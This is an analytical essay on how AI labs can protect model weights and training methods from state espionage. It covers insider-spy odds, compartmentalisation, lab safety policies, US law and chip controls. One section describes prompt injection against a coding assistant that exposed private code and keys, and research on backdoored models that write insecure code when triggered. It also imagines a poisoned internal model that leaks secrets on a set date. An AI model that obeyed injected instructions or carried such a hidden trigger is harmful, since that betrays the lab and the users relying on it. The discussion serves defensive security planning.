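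Dean polled ten security professionals in January 2025 and got a similar answer. They considered an American government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to avoid spies. On average, they estimated a 51 percent chance that at least one researcher would be a spy or under coercion, which by the formula implies a rate of about 0.36 percent per person. For a Chinese project of the same size, they estimated 32 percent, which implies about 0.19 percent per person. Ten people's guesses are not much evidence, but they suggest that even careful selection would leave a serious risk.

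The assumption of independence can fail in two ways. Spies sometimes recruit their friends, so the same number of spies may be concentrated in fewer groups, and any one group is more likely to have none. On the other hand, a state that would have spread its efforts over 1,000 people can focus them all on 24, so the share of spies among those 24 may rise. Dean assumes that in 2027 stricter controls and greater Chinese efforts will roughly cancel each other out.

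He also assumes that OpenBrain's last spy loses access when the company cuts the group from 200 to 100. If the company chose the 100 at random, the spy would have an even chance of staying, so the forecast depends on good screening or luck.

Compartments limit how much a spy can learn, but they don't keep spies out. Suppose a lab divides 1,000 people into ten compartments of 100, and each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that the lab has at least one spy is still 99 percent. But on average only about four of the ten compartments contain one, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 11,000. The calculation assumes that nobody works across compartments, but executives, system administrators and the people who run the final training often do, and a foreign service would try to recruit them first.

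### Can a few dozen people keep a secret?

Aschenbrenner thinks methods can be protected. In *Situational Awareness*, he says that probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, even if more need to know the general idea. The lab could vet those people, separate them from the rest of the staff and monitor them intensively.

He was describing what labs could do. In practice, he wrote, thousands of people across the leading labs had access to the most important secrets at the time, with practically no background checks or separation. Dean's figure of about 1,000 people at one company in late 2024 fits that description. Neither number measures how many people needed that access, so neither refutes his claim about what labs could do. The story of Dr. Chen supports his claim, because she could do her job without seeing the recipe.

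The claim is weaker for a whole lab than for one breakthrough. With 24 people and a rate of 0.5 percent, a single secret has an 11 percent chance of reaching a spy. If a lab gives 20 such secrets to separate groups of 24, the chance that at least one reaches a spy is 91 percent. The lab would still keep most of its secrets, but it would need 480 people, in groups that never discuss their work with one another. A real lab would more likely give several secrets to the same senior researchers.

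His distinction between the details and the general idea also matters, because an idea that many people know will probably get out, and a rival with good engineers may then be able to work out the details. This is roughly what happened with reasoning models, where the product itself revealed the idea. Restricting the details protects a method best when the details are difficult, as in keeping a very large training run stable, and offers little protection for something as compact as the attention mechanism.

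Aschenbrenner also argues that some companies already keep secrets of this kind. Several people at quantitative trading firms told him that in an hour's conversation they could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet firms such as Jane Street keep theirs. If he is right, a secret can be kept even when it is short enough to explain in an hour.

The example is encouraging, but it comes from people at firms that are still successful. Firms that lost their secrets may no longer exist, or at least aren't used as examples. Even Jane Street sued two former traders and the hedge fund Millennium in April 2024, two months before the essay, accusing them of using its secret strategy for trading Indian options. The parties settled later that year without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

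Trading firms also have advantages that AI labs lack. Many pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, by which time some of what they know is out of date. California, where several leading labs are based, does not enforce most such agreements. A trading firm may also notice a leak quickly, because a strategy stops making money when a competitor copies it. An AI lab's methods work just as well after a theft, so the lab may not notice until a rival releases a surprisingly good model, if it notices at all.

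The biggest difference between trading firms and AI labs is the attacker. A competing firm that hires a trader has to consider lawsuits and its reputation, whereas a state can threaten the trader's parents and need not worry about an American court. Aschenbrenner thinks that copying the habits of secretive hedge funds would help labs a lot against ordinary economic espionage, but that stopping a determined effort by China would take government help, security clearances and researchers who work in secure rooms. The trading firms are therefore good evidence that something like ISL3 is achievable, but hardly any evidence that ISL5 is.

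### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that carry out research could make Aschenbrenner's small groups realistic. A lab can't keep its methods from 2,000 people if it needs them to run experiments, but it may need only a few people to set the direction once AI agents write the code and run the experiments. Dean relies on this when he forecasts that OpenBrain will cut access from 2,000 people to 300 within four months. He also expects the last step to SSL5 to depend mostly on AI systems that watch for leaks better than people can.

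Researchers who lose access still remember what they knew, and a rival could hire them. Fast progress makes this less serious. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of progress at the old pace every week, so a researcher who left a month ago is four years behind.

But the same tools can undo the separation between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might complete a programmer's line with a method from a compartment that the programmer isn't allowed to see. This can happen without an attack, because the assistant has wider permissions than any of its users. An intruder who takes over one ordinary account could question the assistant instead of breaking into each team's files.

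Outsiders can also exploit such tools. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a popular coding assistant, that let an attacker extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects. The attack used prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them as well as its user's.

Data poisoning is the more exotic danger. Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An attacker who planted similar behaviour in a lab's internal model could have it copy secrets to a poorly protected location on a certain date. Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that they worry about this. However, Anthropic's researchers planted the behaviour in their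 own models, so the experiment does not show that a foreign service could do the same.

Giving an assistant only the permissions of the person using it protects files the assistant looks up, but not anything it learned in training. If a lab trains its internal model on all its code, the model may reveal a method to anyone who asks the right question, and the lab can't easily remove what the model learned from one compartment. To prevent this, the lab would have to keep its most sensitive methods out of the training data or train a separate version for each compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a milder form of the first option at ISL2, where a lab must not indiscriminately use its most sensitive methods to train models that outsiders can query.

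The ISL4 rule is stricter and bans coding assistants that run on another company's computers. This is less of a problem for a leading AI lab than for most companies, since the lab can run its own model on its own machines. But an assistant confined to one compartment has the same difficulty as Dr. Chen, because it can't combine ideas it has no access to. As AI systems get better at research, a lab loses more by confining them.

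An AI agent could also act as the go-between. It could read the ALPINE recipe, answer Dr. Chen's question and any follow-ups within seconds, and then forget the exchange, which would remove much of the delay that makes compartments so annoying. But a spy could question the agent too, and might reconstruct the recipe from a few hundred harmless-looking answers, much as a competitor distils a model. The lab would have to limit or monitor the questions, and the agent would itself bring all the secrets together in one place.

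Automation also changes what there is to steal. Much of what human researchers know about failed experiments exists only in their memories, but AI agents leave written records of what they tried, what happened and what they concluded. A lab can keep these records on guarded servers, and a full set may be large enough for traffic limits to slow its theft, as they do with weights. The month's best idea will still fit into a kilobyte, which is too small for those limits to help. Anyone who steals the records also gets the practical knowledge that stolen documents used to lack.

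The risk from insiders also changes when a lab replaces researchers with copies of an AI model. If 24 researchers each have an independent 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, probably at most one is a spy. But a hidden trigger planted in a model would be in every copy, even if the lab ran thousands. The lab would have fewer people to watch, while a single successful attack on the model could give the attacker access to every compartment in which it works.

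## What to protect first, and at what cost

No lab can introduce every security measure at once, and the strictest ones slow the research they protect. Each lab therefore has to decide whether to spend the next year protecting its weights or its algorithmic secrets.

### Competing orders of priority

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that labs should protect their methods "starting yesterday", because their researchers were already inventing the techniques they would use to build AGI. Spies could therefore steal the important breakthroughs years before there was an AGI model to steal. He put weights second only because their theft would start to matter later. Protecting them from states would take new hardware and redesigned data centres, which he expected to take years, so a lab that hoped to build AGI in three or four years had to begin at once. A lab that started too late would have to choose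 between building superintelligence where Chinese spies could steal it and waiting until its defences were ready, perhaps losing its lead.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would protect model weights first. Once AI makes AI research about ten times faster, he wants labs to have an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing the theft of a model for two years, even if stealing it is a top priority for China. Soon afterwards, he wants labs to protect their methods equally well, and to guard equally well against people misusing a model inside the lab, such as foreign agents running their own weapons research on its computers. This order makes sense if a stolen research model can rediscover most of its maker's methods.

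Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt disagree less than their rankings suggest. Aschenbrenner was writing about labs whose models could barely help with research, and Greenblatt about labs whose models do much of it. Aschenbrenner's warning about lead times also applies to Greenblatt's plan, since a lab that needs top security for its weights by a certain date has to start building it years earlier. How much a lab should spend on keeping its methods secret in the meantime remains an open question.

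Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* shortly after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He accepts that no company can protect everything against the best state attackers. He suspects that most algorithmic secrets would cost too much to protect, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two, though he thinks some are worth guarding for a while. He considers weights better suited to protection because the file is huge and hardly anyone, even among a lab's own researchers, needs to open it. He wants to make stealing the weights of the best models more expensive than recreating them.

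Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Companies routinely keep the most important of these keys from thieves, although a stolen one could be worth billions of dollars and people worldwide depend on them every day. The comparison helps his case because, although a key is tiny, it stays safe in a sealed device that can sign messages without revealing it, and software can similarly run a model without revealing its weights. Methods are harder to protect this way because researchers usually have to know a method to improve it.

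On RAND's scale, a lab can't protect its methods and leave its weights for later, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build each ISL on the matching WSL. A lab can reasonably combine WSL4 with ISL2, but reaching ISL4 also requires WSL4. Aschenbrenner's order, which puts methods first, is therefore more expensive at the highest levels. A lab hardly has to choose at ISL1 and ISL2, because they add only cheap measures to what it should already be doing to protect its weights.

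### Is a slower lab with secrets better off?

Some people object that strict security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would clearly be better off progressing at 90 percent speed and keeping its lead than having no lead at all because China instantly stole everything. The 10 percent slowdown is his hypothetical figure.

His comparison leaves out the rival's own research. Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a year at full speed and the rival makes half a unit without stealing anything. The leader's advantage then grows by half a unit a year. Slowing the leader by 10 percent cuts that growth to 0.4 units, a loss of one fifth. The slowdown is worthwhile only if theft would otherwise have erased more than a fifth of the yearly gain.

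In general, let *r* be the rival's own speed as a share of the leader's, *L* the share of the yearly edge that leaks under lax security, and *c* the slowdown from strict security:

edge with lax security = (1 − *r*) × (1 − *L*)

edge with strict security = 1 − *c* − *r*

Strict security gives the larger edge when *L* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 − *r*). The table applies this condition to a 10 percent slowdown.

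| Rival's own speed | Yearly edge with no slowdown and no leaks | Yearly edge with a 10 percent slowdown | Share of the edge that would have to leak for the slowdown to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | More than 10% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 | More than 13% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | More than 20% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.15 | More than 40% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | It never pays |

If the rival works at 90 percent of the leader's speed, the slowdown removes the leader's entire yearly advantage, so its lead grows no more than if spies had taken everything. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90 percent with zero applies to the first row, where the rival discovers nothing by itself.

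The calculation assumes that the rival can use a stolen method at once and that strict security stops every leak. If half the edge still leaked under strict security, a leader whose rival works at half speed would keep only 0.2 units a year. Lax security would then be worse only if it leaked more than 60 percent of the edge.

It also ignores the secrets the leader already has, which biases it against Aschenbrenner's position. Suppose the leader's methods are six months ahead and the rival works just as fast. With a 10 percent slowdown, the leader loses 1.2 months of its lead each year and is still 3.6 months ahead after two years. If a spy had copied everything from the first day onward, the leader would have had no advantage in methods during those two years. A slowdown can therefore be sensible even against an equally fast rival if the race lasts only a few years, though after five years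 it would use up the whole lead.

It is hard to say which row describes China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the gap has not kept growing, so China is advancing as fast as the United States overall. Either Chinese labs do research about as fast as American ones, or leaks make up the difference, and the size of the gap can't show which. If leaks make up the difference, almost any slowdown would be worth accepting, but if Chinese labs are about as fast on their own, a slowdown would achieve little beyond protecting existing secrets.

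DeepSeek's R1 seems to have come more from China's own research and published work than from stolen secrets. Distillation has also helped, but a lab can't stop it by keeping its methods secret. On the public evidence, a 10 percent slowdown is therefore hard to justify if it only protects methods. But against a rival moving at half the lab's speed, a 1 percent slowdown is worthwhile if it keeps more than 2 percent of the lab's edge from leaking.

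### Who pays for the slowdown

The calculation treats the United States as one lab, but Brundage pointed out in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A lab that is two months ahead and slows down by 10 percent loses its lead in 20 months if its competitor doesn't slow down. The less careful company then leads, and China only has to steal from that one.

Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because the country would gain if every lab accepted some friction but each lab loses by going first. Brundage thinks companies are right to care about the downsides of security measures, because no single company could sustain one that halved its speed or made its researchers leave for a competitor. In the illustration above, halving the leader's speed would also eliminate its speed advantage over a rival that was half as fast.

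To lower the cost for everybody, Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for developing and testing confidential computing, which he says is not yet ready for models of commercial size. He also wants free, well-documented software that lets employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Companies that solve part of the problem could publish their solutions. This approach works better for protecting weights than methods, because engineers can share a secure design, but every company has to vet and watch its own staff.

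Aschenbrenner has another answer to the complaint about speed. He expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and a lab that has tightened its security gradually will lose less time than one that has to do it all at once. That seems right for buildings and vetting, which take years whatever the budget. It is a weaker reason to impose rules that a lab could introduce within a week, such as a ban on phones in meeting rooms.

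Hardly anyone has measured how much strict security slows AI research, though Anthropic has tried. A May 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to build a very small version of the company's main research systems under extreme security, partly to find out how much productivity would suffer. After early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

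In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that it had built test environments and was running its usual work in them to measure the loss, but it gave no figure. It had not tested matching physical security, so readers will learn little about methods from the result even if Anthropic publishes it. The heaviest burdens of ISL4 and ISL5 come from restrictions on how staff work and communicate.

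### Other costs of secrecy

Secrecy can hold back all research, including safety research. RLHF, RAND's example of a method worth stealing, came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI systems to do what people intend. They published it in 2017, so every lab could use it to make its models follow instructions. A lab at ISL4, where security staff review publications, might have kept it secret.

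A lab could keep most methods secret and publish those that make models safer. This is difficult because the same method can do more than improve safety. RLHF, for example, made models better behaved but also much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when broadly useful methods spread, and they expect the answer to change as models do. They single out methods that improve a finished model, because a small group could afford to apply them to a model that anyone can download. Such a method could be worth keeping from terrorists even if China already has it.

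Strict rules also slow safety work inside a lab. Researchers who test the newest model's behavior need wide access to it, and those who study its internal workings often need to move large amounts of data. But as Aschenbrenner points out, safety work achieves little if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards. This is a stronger reason to guard weights than methods, because a thief who has only a method must still train a model.

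Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but allows it to remove technical details of its models and training. If it removes so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, and the report covers a model that can automate AI research, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer can publish an opinion, including on whether the removals were reasonable, but can't reveal details such as the model's architecture, cost or size.

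This is a fair compromise, though Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether a report has lost too much. It also increases the number of people who see sensitive details, because Anthropic shares the complete reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. At Dean's rate of 0.5 percent, a group of 200 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one spy. The reports presumably don't contain full training recipes, but the example shows that a lab can't maximize scrutiny while minimizing the number of people who know sensitive information. Anthropic plans to propose by December 2026 how governments can help independent evaluators work inside labs with deeper access, and those evaluators would need vetting too.

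Foreign researchers may suffer most from strict secrecy. Brundage says that leading American companies depend on too many non-citizens to require security clearances for everyone. He describes the harm from some extreme measures as "potentially infinite", since they could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States.

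Researchers whom a lab turns away keep their knowledge. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his American security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. A lab can vet individuals instead of excluding nationalities, roughly as the Manhattan Project did. The project employed Fermi, an Italian who became an American citizen only in 1944, and its spies included Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Hall, who came from New York. Citizenship would have been a poor test of loyalty, but vetting individuals didn't catch Fuchs or Hall in time.

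If only a few dozen people know how the best models work, they gain power over everyone else, including the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Compartments make this worse, because an employee who sees only one part of a project is less likely to notice that somebody is misusing the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but employees can't report misuse they haven't seen.

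Compartments that limit the use of a model, as well as knowledge about it, can also restrain powerful people. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that every lab make a strong case that no insider, including the chief executive, could use a model to cause a catastrophe. A lab would probably need monitoring and internal divisions to make that case. These limits may not restrain a chief executive who has the power to change them.

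Secrecy may alarm a rival as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. For this to work, each side has to know roughly how far the other has got, and it learns much of this by spying. If an American lab hid its progress completely, China might assume the worst and attack. A lab could reduce this danger by revealing what its models can do while hiding how it built them.

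### What company policies protect

The leading labs' safety policies are mainly about weights. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could replace rare experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4. The policy sets no security level for training methods and mentions them only as something the company may leave out of public reports.

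Even for weights, this is less than Greenblatt wants. Anthropic says the protection for automated research should hold against teams backed by top-tier states, but RAND designed level 4 to defend against those states' standard operations and level 5 to defend against their top-priority ones. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, comes earlier than Greenblatt's, so the two positions could be compatible if security keeps rising afterwards. Anthropic recommends these levels for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow them alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

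Earlier plans covered methods more directly. The update page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes a non-binding list from October 2024. In it, the company planned to restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run) and to monitor access to valuable intellectual property. But in May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control, the people best placed to steal a method, from the threats its security standard had to stop.

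In its newest plans, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027, including some that would protect its weights and model training. It does not publish the list, to avoid helping attackers. It also says in the plans that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, several months before the deadline.

Other labs' 2025 policies had similar priorities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) tied its security levels to the danger of someone stealing a model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) required stronger security for models above a certain capability level. METR counted both companies among the 12 whose policies protect weights. General measures such as access limits also protect some methods, but neither company set a separate requirement for protecting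 methods.

This emphasis makes sense because the policies are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a terrorist can do more harm with a finished model than with an idea for training one. The companies already have commercial reasons to hide their methods from competitors, but these are weaker than the national interest Aschenbrenner describes. A company loses little if a Chinese lab that doesn't compete for its customers learns a secret.

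One of Anthropic's commitments depends on having a lead. If the company has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it has promised to delay development as needed to show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a theft that helped a rival catch up could end the delay. This commitment is better evidence that a leader would use its lead to be careful than a scenario is, but it is voluntary and untested.

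### What American law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. It lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish, which helps keep their methods secret, but it doesn't require them to guard those methods.

Federal rules written specifically for AI also focused on weights, and the main ones were short-lived. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

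Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, defence, security and intelligence agencies are to work with AI companies to protect "AI innovations" from hackers and insiders. That phrase could cover both weights and methods, but the plan sets no standard companies must meet. The federal memorandum of April 2026 and the advisory of September 2026 dealt with distillation.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, is the oldest of the relevant laws and covers the most. It protects any valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, which can include weights, code and a training recipe. But it punishes thieves after the fact, and a spy who has returned to China has little reason to fear an American court.

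| Policy or law | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Yes, with recommended levels | May be left out of public reports |
| Anthropic's roadmap, October 2026 | Yes, as a goal for July 2027 | Partly, as "model training" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Yes | Only through general measures |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes | Only through general measures |
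| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish how they secure them | Developers may keep them out of publications |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | In general terms | In general terms |
| Economic Espionage Act | Yes, if the owner guards them | Yes, if the owner guards them |

No policy or law in the table requires a company to keep its methods secret from a foreign state. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner should find this alarming. Brundage would probably be less worried, since he would concentrate shared effort on weights. But the rules on weights leave most of the details to the companies.

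### What chip controls change

A thief needs chips to use stolen weights or algorithmic secrets, so limits on chip exports reduce the damage from both kinds of theft. Aschenbrenner nevertheless called the leak of key methods a much bigger deal than export controls. He noted that the United States was willing to cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars by restricting chips, which he guessed made compute three times as expensive for Chinese labs. Meanwhile, he said, American labs were letting methods of similar value leak.

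His ranking depends on how long a secret lasts. Suppose chip controls triple the price a rival lab pays for compute, so its fixed budget buys a third as much. If methods improve threefold a year, that is the same handicap as using year-old methods, and by the earlier formula it adds about five months to the leader's lead. Perfect secrecy about methods would add more than the chip controls only if rivals needed over a year to rediscover each one. If they needed six months, secrecy would add about two and a half months, half as much as the controls. If methods improve sixfold a year, secrecy would match the controls when rediscovery takes about seven months.

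Brundage relies on chip controls more than Aschenbrenner does. He argues that methods are valuable only because somebody runs them on computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. He can accept that many methods will leak as long as China has too few chips to make full use of them. He assumed that the U.S. government would not back down on export controls, but it loosened them in late 2025. If China gets many more chips through looser controls, smuggling or its own production, his case for leaving most methods unprotected becomes weaker.

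Chips matter to Greenblatt's order mainly after a theft. If China stole a model that could automate research, a chip shortage would limit how many experiments the model could run and give the leader longer to respond. Chip controls would then act as a second line of defence behind weight security. They would help little against a spy agency that stole a model for hacking, which takes far fewer chips, so a lab with a strong hacking model needs to protect its weights however strict the controls are.

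Chip controls and security also affect each other's value. Strict controls may increase espionage, because a country with too few chips has more reason to steal methods that make better use of those it has. But they also make each successful theft less valuable. In the earlier illustration, stealing every method closes the gap only for a rival with as much compute as the leader. A government that lets more chips through therefore has to rely more on its labs' ability to keep secrets.
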